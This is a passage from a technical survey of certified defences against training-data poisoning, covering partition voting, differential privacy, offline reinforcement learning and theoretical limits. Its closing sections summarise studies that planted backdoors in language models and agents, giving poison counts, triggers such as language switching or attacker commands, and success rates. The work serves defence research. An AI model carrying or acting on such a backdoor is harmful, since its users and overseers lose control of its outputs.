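To certify that several tokens will all stay the same, the defender takes the smallest of their radii. If the training data changes by no more than that amount, the first token stays the same, so the models choose the second token after the same text. The same reasoning applies to each later token.

To certify against a harmful phrase, the defender takes each token in turn, gives the ensemble the prompt and the phrase's earlier tokens, and computes how much poisoning it would take to make the ensemble write that token. An attacker who wants the exact phrase needs every token, so the largest of these amounts is already a valid lower bound. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest instead, which is more cautious because it also covers a model that has already started writing the harmful text.

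Voting on every token is slow, since all base models must vote on one token before any can start on the next. It is faster for each model to write a phrase of several tokens by itself and then vote on phrases. TPA works as before, with phrases as the classes. Longer phrases need fewer rounds of voting but split the votes more. In tests with five-token phrases, the validity guarantees were similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often more robust than early ones because the models tended to revert to standard refusals.

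In a conversation, the attacker may have to succeed more than once. If a user answers dangerous advice with "Are you sure?", the poisoned model has to repeat the advice. The same changes to the training data must work for every reply, so Ghitu and Wicker extend the collective certificates for bagging. They use an integer program to find the largest number of prompts on which one attack can produce the harmful output.

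### Tool calls

The largest experiment concerns agents that call external tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of tool calls, covering 150 tools, from the Toucan dataset. They split the examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, on each part. Every valid tool call other than the correct one counted as harmful.

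For the median call, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data. The maximum possible with 500 parts is about 250, so the base models must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the calls. Altering about 125 existing examples could have the same effect. These figures should be close to ordinary DPA radii, because the attacker may aim for whichever other valid call takes the fewest changes.

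The ensemble called the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so a wrong call can still have a near-maximal radius. Some of the agreement probably comes from the shared starting model, since fine-tuning on 100 examples can change it only to a limited extent. The certificates don't cover poisoning of that pretrained model. If it already contains a backdoor, all 500 copies may inherit it.

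Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back down but would not reduce the total computation. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers, so that all copies shared the first 13. Responses were almost six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

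### Preference training

The other experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the answer people preferred. The data are Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, split into 20 parts. The harmful target for each prompt is the answer labelled helpful but potentially unsafe.

| Result | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
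|---|---|---|---|
| Stable opening tokens at r = 1, ordinary vote | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Stable opening tokens at r = 1, with run-off | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Stable opening tokens at r = 9, with run-off | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Harmful first token ruled out at r = 9, each prompt separately | 54.8% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| Harmful first token ruled out at r = 9, one attack on 100 prompts | 99.0% | 95.5% | 92.6% |

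The first eight or so tokens, a short clause, are certified against a single insertion or deletion. Against nine changes, only about one token is certified, even with a run-off. The models sample tokens at random, so the defender also has to fix the random seed for generation.

The validity figures of over 90% come from the collective certificate, and they look too high. On Gemma2-2B, the separate calculation shows that seven changes could produce the harmful first token on 34% of prompts. If no base model already votes for that token, the leading token has at most 14 of the 20 votes on each of these prompts. If an attacker then controls nine base models picked at random, the leading token keeps eight votes or fewer in at least 78% of cases, while the harmful token gets nine. Some choice of nine models must therefore succeed on at least 27% of all prompts, but the reported certificate allows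 only 4.5%.

A mistake in the integer program could explain the difference. As printed, it lets the attacker use only the base models that already vote for the harmful token, but the accompanying proof is correct that these models are of no use to the attacker. Until someone repeats the calculation, it is safer to rely on the figures for separate prompts.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, is much more stable under their certificates than DPO. However, their experiments do not isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised experiments split the training data into 500 parts and had models choose among valid tool calls, while the DPO experiments used 20 parts and had models write free text. More parts and a narrower choice of outputs would each raise the certified radii under either training method.

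They also measured a real backdoor attack. It altered about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They defined the attack's success as the increase, compared with a clean model, in how often the model mentions the subject after the trigger. In the strongest case, success fell from 48.9% with a single OLMo-1B model to 5.7% with the ensemble. The ensemble reduced success for all three models and all four subjects, and kept it at or below 6%.

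The certificates cannot explain this drop, because an attack on 10% of the data is likely to poison every part. Shorter training may be one cause. To keep the total computation equal, each base model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the base models had less time to learn the backdoor. A comparison with a single model trained for 250 steps would show how much the vote contributes to the drop.

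An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, and some defences keep a single model instead. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who swap the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. Its method removes or down-weights the pairs with the most impact on training. Removal worked best when the attacker had concentrated on those pairs.

### Votes over policies

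An agent that plays a game or drives a car faces the same difficulty as a language model, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from logged data without trying any actions itself. The data consist of trajectories, each a record of the states, actions and rewards in one episode. An attacker who contributes logs can poison the training data.

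COPA applies partition voting to policies, which vote on every action. The attack size counts trajectories, and replacing one counts as two changes.

Some moments are much easier to attack than others. When the ball approaches the paddle in the video game Breakout, the policies may disagree about which way to move, and one wrong action can lose the point. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the votes over the last few states. Suppose 50 policies split 26 to 24 in the current state and 40 to 10 in favor of the same action in each of the previous three. The current vote alone has a radius of at most one. Over all four states, the count is 146 to 54, a gap of 92. An attacker who controls one policy can change its four votes and close the gap by at most eight, so the radius is at least 11.

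Older votes help only if the right action seldom changes. The table shows results for policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, with the training data split into 50 parts. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, and Highway is a driving simulator.

| Game | Reward, one policy trained on all data | Reward, vote on current state | Reward, vote over four states | Average radius, current state | Average radius, four states |
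|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, moving forward is usually right, and the older votes help slightly. In the other two games, the older votes make the agent too slow to react. Even the largest radii covered only about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway data and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout data.

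A certificate for each action does not bound the total reward, because one changed action can take the agent into states that the clean policy never visits. At each state, COPA therefore uses the rule for chosen tokens above to find every action that an attacker with r changes could make the policies choose. It simulates each one, repeats the process from each resulting state, and takes the lowest total reward on any branch as the bound.

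The search works only in deterministic games with a finite set of actions, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues therefore stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. By then, the policies had earned rewards of only four and two, respectively, even without poisoning.

### Bounding the total reward with noise

Differential privacy gives a bound on total reward without a search. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train policies with clipped and noisy updates. If the total reward always lies between 0 and b, and its average on the received data is J, then the average after the attack is at least

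e^(−ε)(J − bδ),

where ε and δ are the group-privacy parameters for r changes. This is the attack-cost bound for private learners, with reward in place of cost. It also holds for games with randomness and for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. A version based on Rényi differential privacy gave stronger guarantees.

The method can provide transition-level certificates, which cover changes to single steps in the log, or trajectory-level certificates, which cover changes to whole episodes. Each altered step or trajectory counts as one change. For trajectory-level certificates, training clips the combined update from each trajectory, much as federated learning clips each user's update.

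To certify single actions, the defender trains 50 policies, each with fresh noise, and counts how many choose each action. Liu and colleagues compared this method with COPA's vote on the current state, which also used 50 policies, at noise levels that gave similar rewards.

| Game | Method | Average reward | Average radius (trajectories) | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
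| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 326 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 321 | 7.6 | 99 |

The paper's claim that radii are about five times larger applies to the largest radius. In Breakout, the average radius barely differs. When an attacker replaces trajectories, COPA's radii are half as large as shown.

Liu and colleagues report that the guaranteed total reward in Freeway stays above half of the original with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of that difference seems to come from dataset size. Their Freeway data had 976 trajectories and COPA's had 121,892, so the percentages correspond to about 70 and 10 poisoned trajectories, respectively.

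The trajectory-level figures also look too large for the training described. If each batch contains about 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, about two of 59 inserted trajectories would appear in every batch. At the noise level in the table, these could shift each update by about one standard deviation of the noise. After 100 updates, the total shift could reach about ten standard deviations of the accumulated noise, but 50 policies that all agree can certify a shift of only about one standard deviation. *Enhancing the Antidote*, which several of the same researchers wrote, underestimated the effect of poisoned examples that share a batch, and these figures may contain the same error. The transition-level results are less doubtful because a batch of 32 steps drawn from two million rarely contains a poisoned one.

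Liu and colleagues also attacked their own policies in Half Cheetah, a simulation of a running robot, by poisoning the training set of 2,000 logged trajectories. At the noise level they used, policies trained on clean data earned an average reward of 87.0. Reversing the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories cut this to 68.5, compared with a certified minimum of 48.8. Doing so in 20% cut it to 61.0, compared with a certified minimum of 23.2. Replacing the rewards with random numbers did less damage. Both attacks changed only the rewards, whereas the certificate also covers changes to states and actions.

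## How the need for data limits the radius

A vote over k disjoint parts can never certify more than k/2 changes, so a defender who wants a larger radius needs more parts. But each base model then trains on only s = N/k examples and makes more mistakes, which narrows the vote gap. If g is the gap as a share of all votes, the radius is about

g × N/(2s).

Halving s doubles the number of votes, so it raises the radius only if g falls by less than half.

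On CIFAR-10, g falls faster than that. The right class's share of the votes, averaged over the test images, equals the average accuracy of the base models. With 50 parts, Levine and Feizi's base models have an accuracy of 56.39%, so the right class gets 28.2 votes on average. If the other 21.8 votes were split evenly among the nine wrong classes, each would get 2.4, so the lead would be 25.8 votes and the radius would be 12. The table shows the same calculation for larger k.

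| k | Examples per base model | Largest possible radius | Average votes for the right class | Radius if wrong votes fell evenly | Measured median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 28 | 12 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 125 | 88 | 34 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 232 | 73 | none |

If the base models' mistakes were spread evenly, more parts would keep raising the radius, even with base models that are right only 23% of the time. The measured medians fall because weak models tend to fail on the same images and predict the same wrong class. On MNIST the mistakes are much closer to even, and the same calculation for 1,200 parts gives a radius of 446, close to the measured median of 448.

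The median also doesn't show that the best k depends on the attack size. Rezaei and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Finite Aggregation, the variant of DPA with overlapping training sets, with d = 16. At an attack size of 10, k = 50 gives 48.85% and k = 250 gives 46.52%. At 20, k = 50 gives 19.90% and k = 250 gives 37.56%. Above 25, k = 50 certifies no images, while k = 250 still certifies 11.09% of them at an attack size of 60.

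Collecting more data raises the radius but not the share of poisoned data that the vote tolerates. With s fixed at 1,000, ten times as many CIFAR-10 images would allow 500 parts and a median radius of about 90, which is still 0.018% of the training set. To tolerate a larger share, the defender needs base models that learn from fewer examples. (All of this assumes that one changed example can flip a base model's vote. EnsembleCert drops that assumption for label flips, and it sometimes certifies more with fewer parts.)

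### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that a similar limit applies to every defence, whether or not it uses votes. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that if one example in every n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit would be about 50, though the conjecture does not specify the constant factor.

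The formal version concerns a single input x, whose most likely label is y. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the learner no more likely to predict y than a random guess would be. The attacker needs to change at most a constant times N/n examples on average, where altering an example counts as two changes.

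Since n is defined for each input, it can vary within a dataset. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should also be harder to poison. The conjecture has to exclude learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always predicts "cat", because they cannot be poisoned.

### Two nearby distributions

The main argument for the conjecture compares two distributions of training data that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common kinds of image, and the learner can already group the images by kind but does not know the groups' labels. In one distribution, cats have label 0 and dogs have label 1, and in the other these labels are swapped. The remaining 80% of examples are the same in both. The total variation distance Δ between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is therefore 0.2.

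A learner trained on no examples of cats or dogs cannot determine which world its data came from. The chance that n clean examples include at least one cat or dog is at most nΔ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ examples or more to label cats reliably.

An attacker can use the same similarity by swapping the labels of all cats and dogs. The swap changes a share Δ of the examples and makes the data look exactly like clean data from the other world, so no learner can detect it from the data alone. To reduce the learner to guessing, the attacker picks one of the ten labels at random and swaps it with the cats' label. A learner that treats all labels alike then labels a cat correctly with probability exactly 1/10.

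Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task this way:

| Task | Clean examples needed, at least | Poisoned examples that suffice, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Matching C known groups to C labels | order of C | order of N/C |
| Memorising unrelated labels for m inputs | order of m | order of N/m |
| Telling apart C classes that form round Gaussian clouds | order of C/Δ | order of ΔN/C |

In the last row, Δ is the distance between two clouds. The distance between the clouds' centres equals the difference between the input's distances to the two nearest class centres.

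In each row the two quantities are inversely proportional, as the conjecture predicts. But the first quantity is only a lower bound on n, and the conjecture also requires n to be no larger than this bound, up to a constant factor. This holds for the first two tasks, where a single relevant example reveals the label. It can fail when labels are noisy, and then the limit of N/n on the radius is too low.

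For example, suppose an input has label 1 in 51% of cases and label 0 in 49%, and the learner predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. It needs about 4,100 clean examples to pick label 1 with 90% probability, so with a million training examples, N/n is about 240. Yet label 1 leads by about 20,000 examples, so the attacker needs about 20,000 insertions or deletions to overturn the prediction. An attacker who only has to succeed half the time still needs about 10,000 on average. The gap between N/n and the number of changes needed widens as the split approaches even, so no constant factor can close it. The Gaussian result leaves the same gap, because telling two heavily overlapping Gaussians apart takes about 1/Δ² examples rather than 1/Δ.

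The conjecture therefore cannot hold for every input of every task. It remains plausible for tasks with little label noise, which include most image benchmarks in this field.

### More robustness from less data

Where the conjecture holds, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. The defender uses the most data-efficient learner and gives each base model n examples, which allows N/n parts. If the vote gap is a share g of the votes, DPA certifies about g/2 × N/n changes. No defence could tolerate more than a constant times N/n. In practice, the constant factor leaves room for methods such as the run-off election to improve on DPA. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per base model, N/n is 50 and DPA's median radius is nine.

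A defender can then look for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching the data augmentation for DPA's base models to AutoAugment, a published set of policies for training on randomly altered copies of each image. The new base models needed about half as many images to match the accuracy of the old ones on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as many on GTSRB, the traffic-sign benchmark.

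They then raised the number of parts until the base models' accuracy returned to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, the attack size that DPA tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. The formula N/n predicts such gains when n falls to a half or a third of its earlier value.

Augmentation may not explain all of the improvement. The new base models also trained for three to five times as many passes through the data, in batches an eighth of the size, so they received roughly 24 to 40 times as many updates. One of the two augmentation policies for CIFAR-10 came from a search on CIFAR-10, but DPA's proof does not allow the base models to share anything learned from the full training set. The other policy came from ImageNet and gave a similar improvement.

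The experiment shows that DPA benefits from data-efficient learners, but it cannot rule out a better defence. If one existed, the conjecture would imply that it contains a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues examined one such case. On CIFAR-10, a certified defence based on nearest neighbours had tolerated far more poisoning than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA base models that used the same features and took a vote among nearby training images, DPA's certified accuracy became similar to that of the nearest-neighbour defence, so the advantage had come from the features.

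To apply the conjecture, a defender has to know n, which is usually unknown and hard to determine, as Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They also consider the conjecture too pessimistic when attackers can only insert examples and want to raise the overall error. In their tests on linear classifiers without any defence, inserting 3% poisoned data raised the error by less than four percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 points on the Enron spam dataset. They attribute the difference to how well separated and compact the classes are, and to how extreme the inserted examples can be. The attacker in the conjecture is stronger because it can also delete examples and needs to change only one prediction.

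### Limits from learning theory

Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem in which an attacker who knows the test input replaces a fraction η of the training examples, and each replacement counts as one change. The lowest error the best learner can achieve depends on the family of rules it has to compete with, and in particular on the family's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is three.

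Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied the realizable case, where some rule in the family makes no errors on clean data. They proved that any family learnable from clean data stays learnable if the number of replacements, b, grows more slowly than the number of training examples, N. Their learner takes a vote over about √(bN) parts. With a million examples and 100 replacements, there are 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the parts. The vote also gives certificates, and the result holds even if the attacker knows the learner's random choices.

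If the attacker does not know those choices, a single model is enough, although this method gives no certificates. The learner trains the model on a random sample of √(N/b) examples, here 100, which has at least a 99% probability of containing no poisoned examples.

The proof for the vote requires N/b to be at least on the order of n², so it covers about N/n² replacements. With n = 100 and a million examples, that is about 100 replacements, compared with a limit of about 10,000 under the Lethal Dose Conjecture.

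Gao and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot withstand any fixed fraction of poisoned data, however small. In their example with linear classifiers, the attacker flips the labels of examples close to the test input and of examples directly opposite it, so that a different linear classifier fits the poisoned data perfectly. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate as clean data accumulate has to learn this second classifier, because the same dataset could have been clean data labeled by it. With enough data, the attacker can push the learner's error close to 100%.

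Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, avoid this problem by accepting some error even on clean data. Their learner splits the data into about 7ηN parts of 1/(7η) examples, so the parts do not grow with the dataset. If the attacker can replace 0.1% of the examples (η = 0.001), each part has about 143 examples. At most one part in seven contains a replaced example, so the vote can be wrong only if many of the other base models also err. The error is at most a constant times dη.

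Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even if its random choices are secret. Their own learner makes no random choices, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works. It can also certify a number of replacements proportional to ηN for most inputs. (It assigns examples to parts by position, which is safe only because this attacker replaces examples and does not insert or delete any.)

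Noisy labels make the problem harder. In the agnostic case, where no rule in the family has to be perfect, theorists measure how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best rule. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin with an error below 50%. Suppose a learner predicts the more common side in 10,000 recorded tosses. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can raise the learner's error to nearly 100% by altering about 100 records, or 1% of the data.

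A random subsample prevents this. If the learner predicts from a random 100 of the 10,000 tosses, that sample contains about one altered record on average. One record can change the prediction only if the 100 tosses are almost evenly split, which happens roughly one time in ten. The attacker therefore adds an error on the order of 10 percentage points, which is √η for η = 1%.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* extends this result from the coin to all families with a finite VC dimension d. The best possible excess error is on the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For a finite family, the learner uses the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, which picks a rule at random with probability proportional to e^(−t × training error). Lowering t limits how much poisoned examples can shift these probabilities but also weakens the preference for accurate rules, so t is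 chosen to balance the two effects. For an infinite family, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set of representative rules.

The same rate holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices. The learner draws one random number u between 0 and 1 and predicts label 1 whenever the probability of label 1 is at least u. If poisoning lowers that probability from 0.70 to 0.65, the prediction changes only when u lies between 0.65 and 0.70, which happens 5% of the time.

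These rates closely match the error of the best learners on small clean datasets:

| Labels | Error with m clean examples | Error with a fraction η replaced | Does the learner need randomness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule exists | order of d/m | order of dη | No |
| No perfect rule need exist | excess of order √(d/m) | excess of order √(dη) | Yes |

In both rows, replacing a fraction η of the data does about as much harm as leaving the learner with only 1/η clean examples. If a learner needs n clean examples to reach a certain error, it can tolerate about one replacement in every n examples, or N/n in total. The Lethal Dose Conjecture has the same scaling, but here the scaling is a theorem about the hardest distribution for each family. The conjecture extends it to every individual input, which is too strong for the nearly even labels in the earlier example.

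More data does not remove the limit if the attacker still controls the same fraction of it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that for every learner there is a single distribution on which the excess error is on the order of √(dη) at infinitely many dataset sizes.

The constants in these theorems are too loose to determine how much poisoning a defender can tolerate. In the agnostic case, the explicit upper bound is 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), which drops below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. For a family with d = 10, that means fewer than one replacement per two million examples.

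### Partition voting on ImageNet

Most tests of partition voting use datasets of about 50,000 images. Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on ImageNet in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They used much smaller values of k than the earlier studies. In the table, "Top 100" is the share of test images whose correct class is among the ensemble's 100 best guesses.

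| k | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
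| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

With 16 parts, the largest possible radius is eight changes, or about 0.0006% of the training set, and clean accuracy has fallen by 34 percentage points. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 times as many classes, so it has fewer images per class to divide among the parts.

The base models were also narrower than the single model, but this explains little of the loss in accuracy. For k = 4, they had half its width. A network of that width reached 50.72% when trained on all the images and 24.02% when trained on a quarter of them. Some of the loss may come from shorter training, since every model made 20 passes through its own data, regardless of how much there was.

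Easier tasks lose less accuracy when the data is split. Top-100 accuracy falls by only 14 points at 16 parts, because ruling out 900 classes takes less data than picking the right one. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the largest usable k from the data-to-complexity ratio, which is the dataset size divided by the number of examples a model needs to reach the target accuracy. This ratio is N/n again, but a defender can measure it by training single models on smaller and smaller shares of the data.

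Suppose the defender wants the right class among the top 20 guesses for 70% of images. One base model achieves 74.70% with a third of the data and 65.19% with a quarter, so the ratio is between three and four. As an estimate of how many parts the defender can use, this is slightly low, since the vote still reaches 75.95% with four parts and drops to 69.35% with seven. It would be far too low on MNIST, where the vote corrects most of the base models' mistakes. The ratio is most accurate when the base models make similar mistakes, because voting then improves accuracy little.

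The training times fall because Wang and Feizi divided the width of every layer by √k. Partitioning alone does not lengthen training much, since each image trains only one base model. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each narrowed network needs about 1/k of the computation per image. In principle, training the whole ensemble should take 1/k of the original time, and classifying an image with all k networks should take as long as with one full-width network.

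The measured savings were smaller. With 16 parts, training took a little over half the original time instead of a sixteenth, and classification took almost six times as long. One reason is that computation in the first and last layers shrinks only in proportion to the width, and the last layer is large because it scores 1,000 classes. Narrowing the networks still helped, since 16 networks of the original width would have taken about 218 seconds to classify the test images instead of 78. The slowdown also depends on batch size. In batches of 128 images instead of 512, the 16 narrow networks took 119.4 seconds, about eight times as long as the single model.

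## Attack sizes in practice compared with certified radii

For photographs, the median certificate against general poisoning covers at most about 20 changes. Published backdoor attacks usually poison between 20 and several thousand examples. The table lists certified radii for the main methods, which are medians over the test set unless otherwise noted.

| Method and training set | Certified radius | Share of training set | An altered example counts as |
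|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, MNIST, 3,000 parts | 509 | 0.85% | two changes |
| Bagging, MNIST, 1,000 models | at least 100 for 91.1% of images | 0.17% | one change |
| DP-SGD, MNIST, 1,000 models | about 48 if all models agree | 0.08% | two changes |
| DPA, traffic signs, 50 parts | 20 | 0.05% | two changes |
| DPA, CIFAR-10, 50 parts | 9 | 0.018% | two changes |
| Boosted DPA, CIFAR-10, 50 parts | at least 18 | 0.036% | two changes |
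| SS-DPA, CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts | 392 | 0.78% | label flips only, one change each |
| DPA, ImageNet, 16 parts | 8 at most | 0.0006% | two changes |
| Partition vote, tool calls, 500 parts | about 249 | 0.5% | two changes |

The two largest shares against general poisoning come from easy tasks, classifying handwritten digits and choosing among 150 tools. The tool-choice task uses copies of a pretrained model, which the certificate assumes is clean.

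### Attack sizes

Older image backdoor experiments poisoned roughly 0.1% of the training set or more. Wang and Feizi later attacked ImageNet classifiers by poisoning much smaller shares of the training data. The main sources for language models are *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The success rates below are for models without a certified defence.

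| Target | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Inserted or altered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class subset of CIFAR-10 | 20 images | 0.2% | altered | 95.5% |
| EMBER malware detector | 600 programs | 0.1% | altered | 67.2% |
| ImageNet, large trigger | 32 images | 0.0025% | altered | 70.3% |
| ImageNet, one-pixel trigger | 1,281 images | 0.1% | altered | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 0.09% | altered | over 80% |
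| Language model, 600 million parameters | 250 documents | 0.0035% of tokens | inserted | gibberish after the trigger |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | inserted | gibberish after the trigger |
| Command-line agent, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | inserted | 92.7% |

On ImageNet, a vote over 16 parts certifies against at most eight changes, equivalent to four altered images. The smallest attack in the table altered 32 images and succeeded on 70.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, DPA's median radius also covers four altered images, while an attack on a smaller, two-class version of the dataset altered 20.

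Fine-tuning is the exception, because the median radius of 249 for tool calls is larger than the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor, even if each altered example counts as two changes. But the tasks differ, since the attack made the model answer in German and the certificate covers a choice from a short list. When Ghitu and Wicker certified free text, they split the data into 20 parts, so no radius could exceed ten.

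### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to state the size of attacks on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, as a share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned models, cites rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. An attack that needs a fixed share gets harder as datasets grow. At 0.1%, poisoning the training data of a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

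Souly and colleagues tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Models of each size received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio called Chinchilla-optimal, so the largest models read 260 billion tokens. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, which helps separate the effect of data from that of model size. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

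The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They considered text clearly degraded if its perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

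The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack required more samples when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

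Fine-tuning gave similar results. With GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for over 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted curves to their results for this model and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in these curves a hundredfold larger dataset raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by only three to five. The GPT-3.5 curve reaches 80% success at fewer examples than the measurements do, so it is more reliable for the trend than for the exact number needed. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. In the runs with 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

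Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced its success rate to almost zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents survives realistic safety training.

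The figure of 250 also counts only documents that reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text on web pages would get a document through collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages.

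### Tests of the constant number in 2026

Hu and colleagues tried a harder attack. They trained models from scratch on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into command-line agents through further training on only clean data, which included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant, and the other was a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary requests.

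The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. A dash means no reported run.

| Poisoned documents | Rare, 0.6B | Rare, 1.7B | Rare, 4B | Ordinary, 0.6B | Ordinary, 1.7B | Ordinary, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
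| about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

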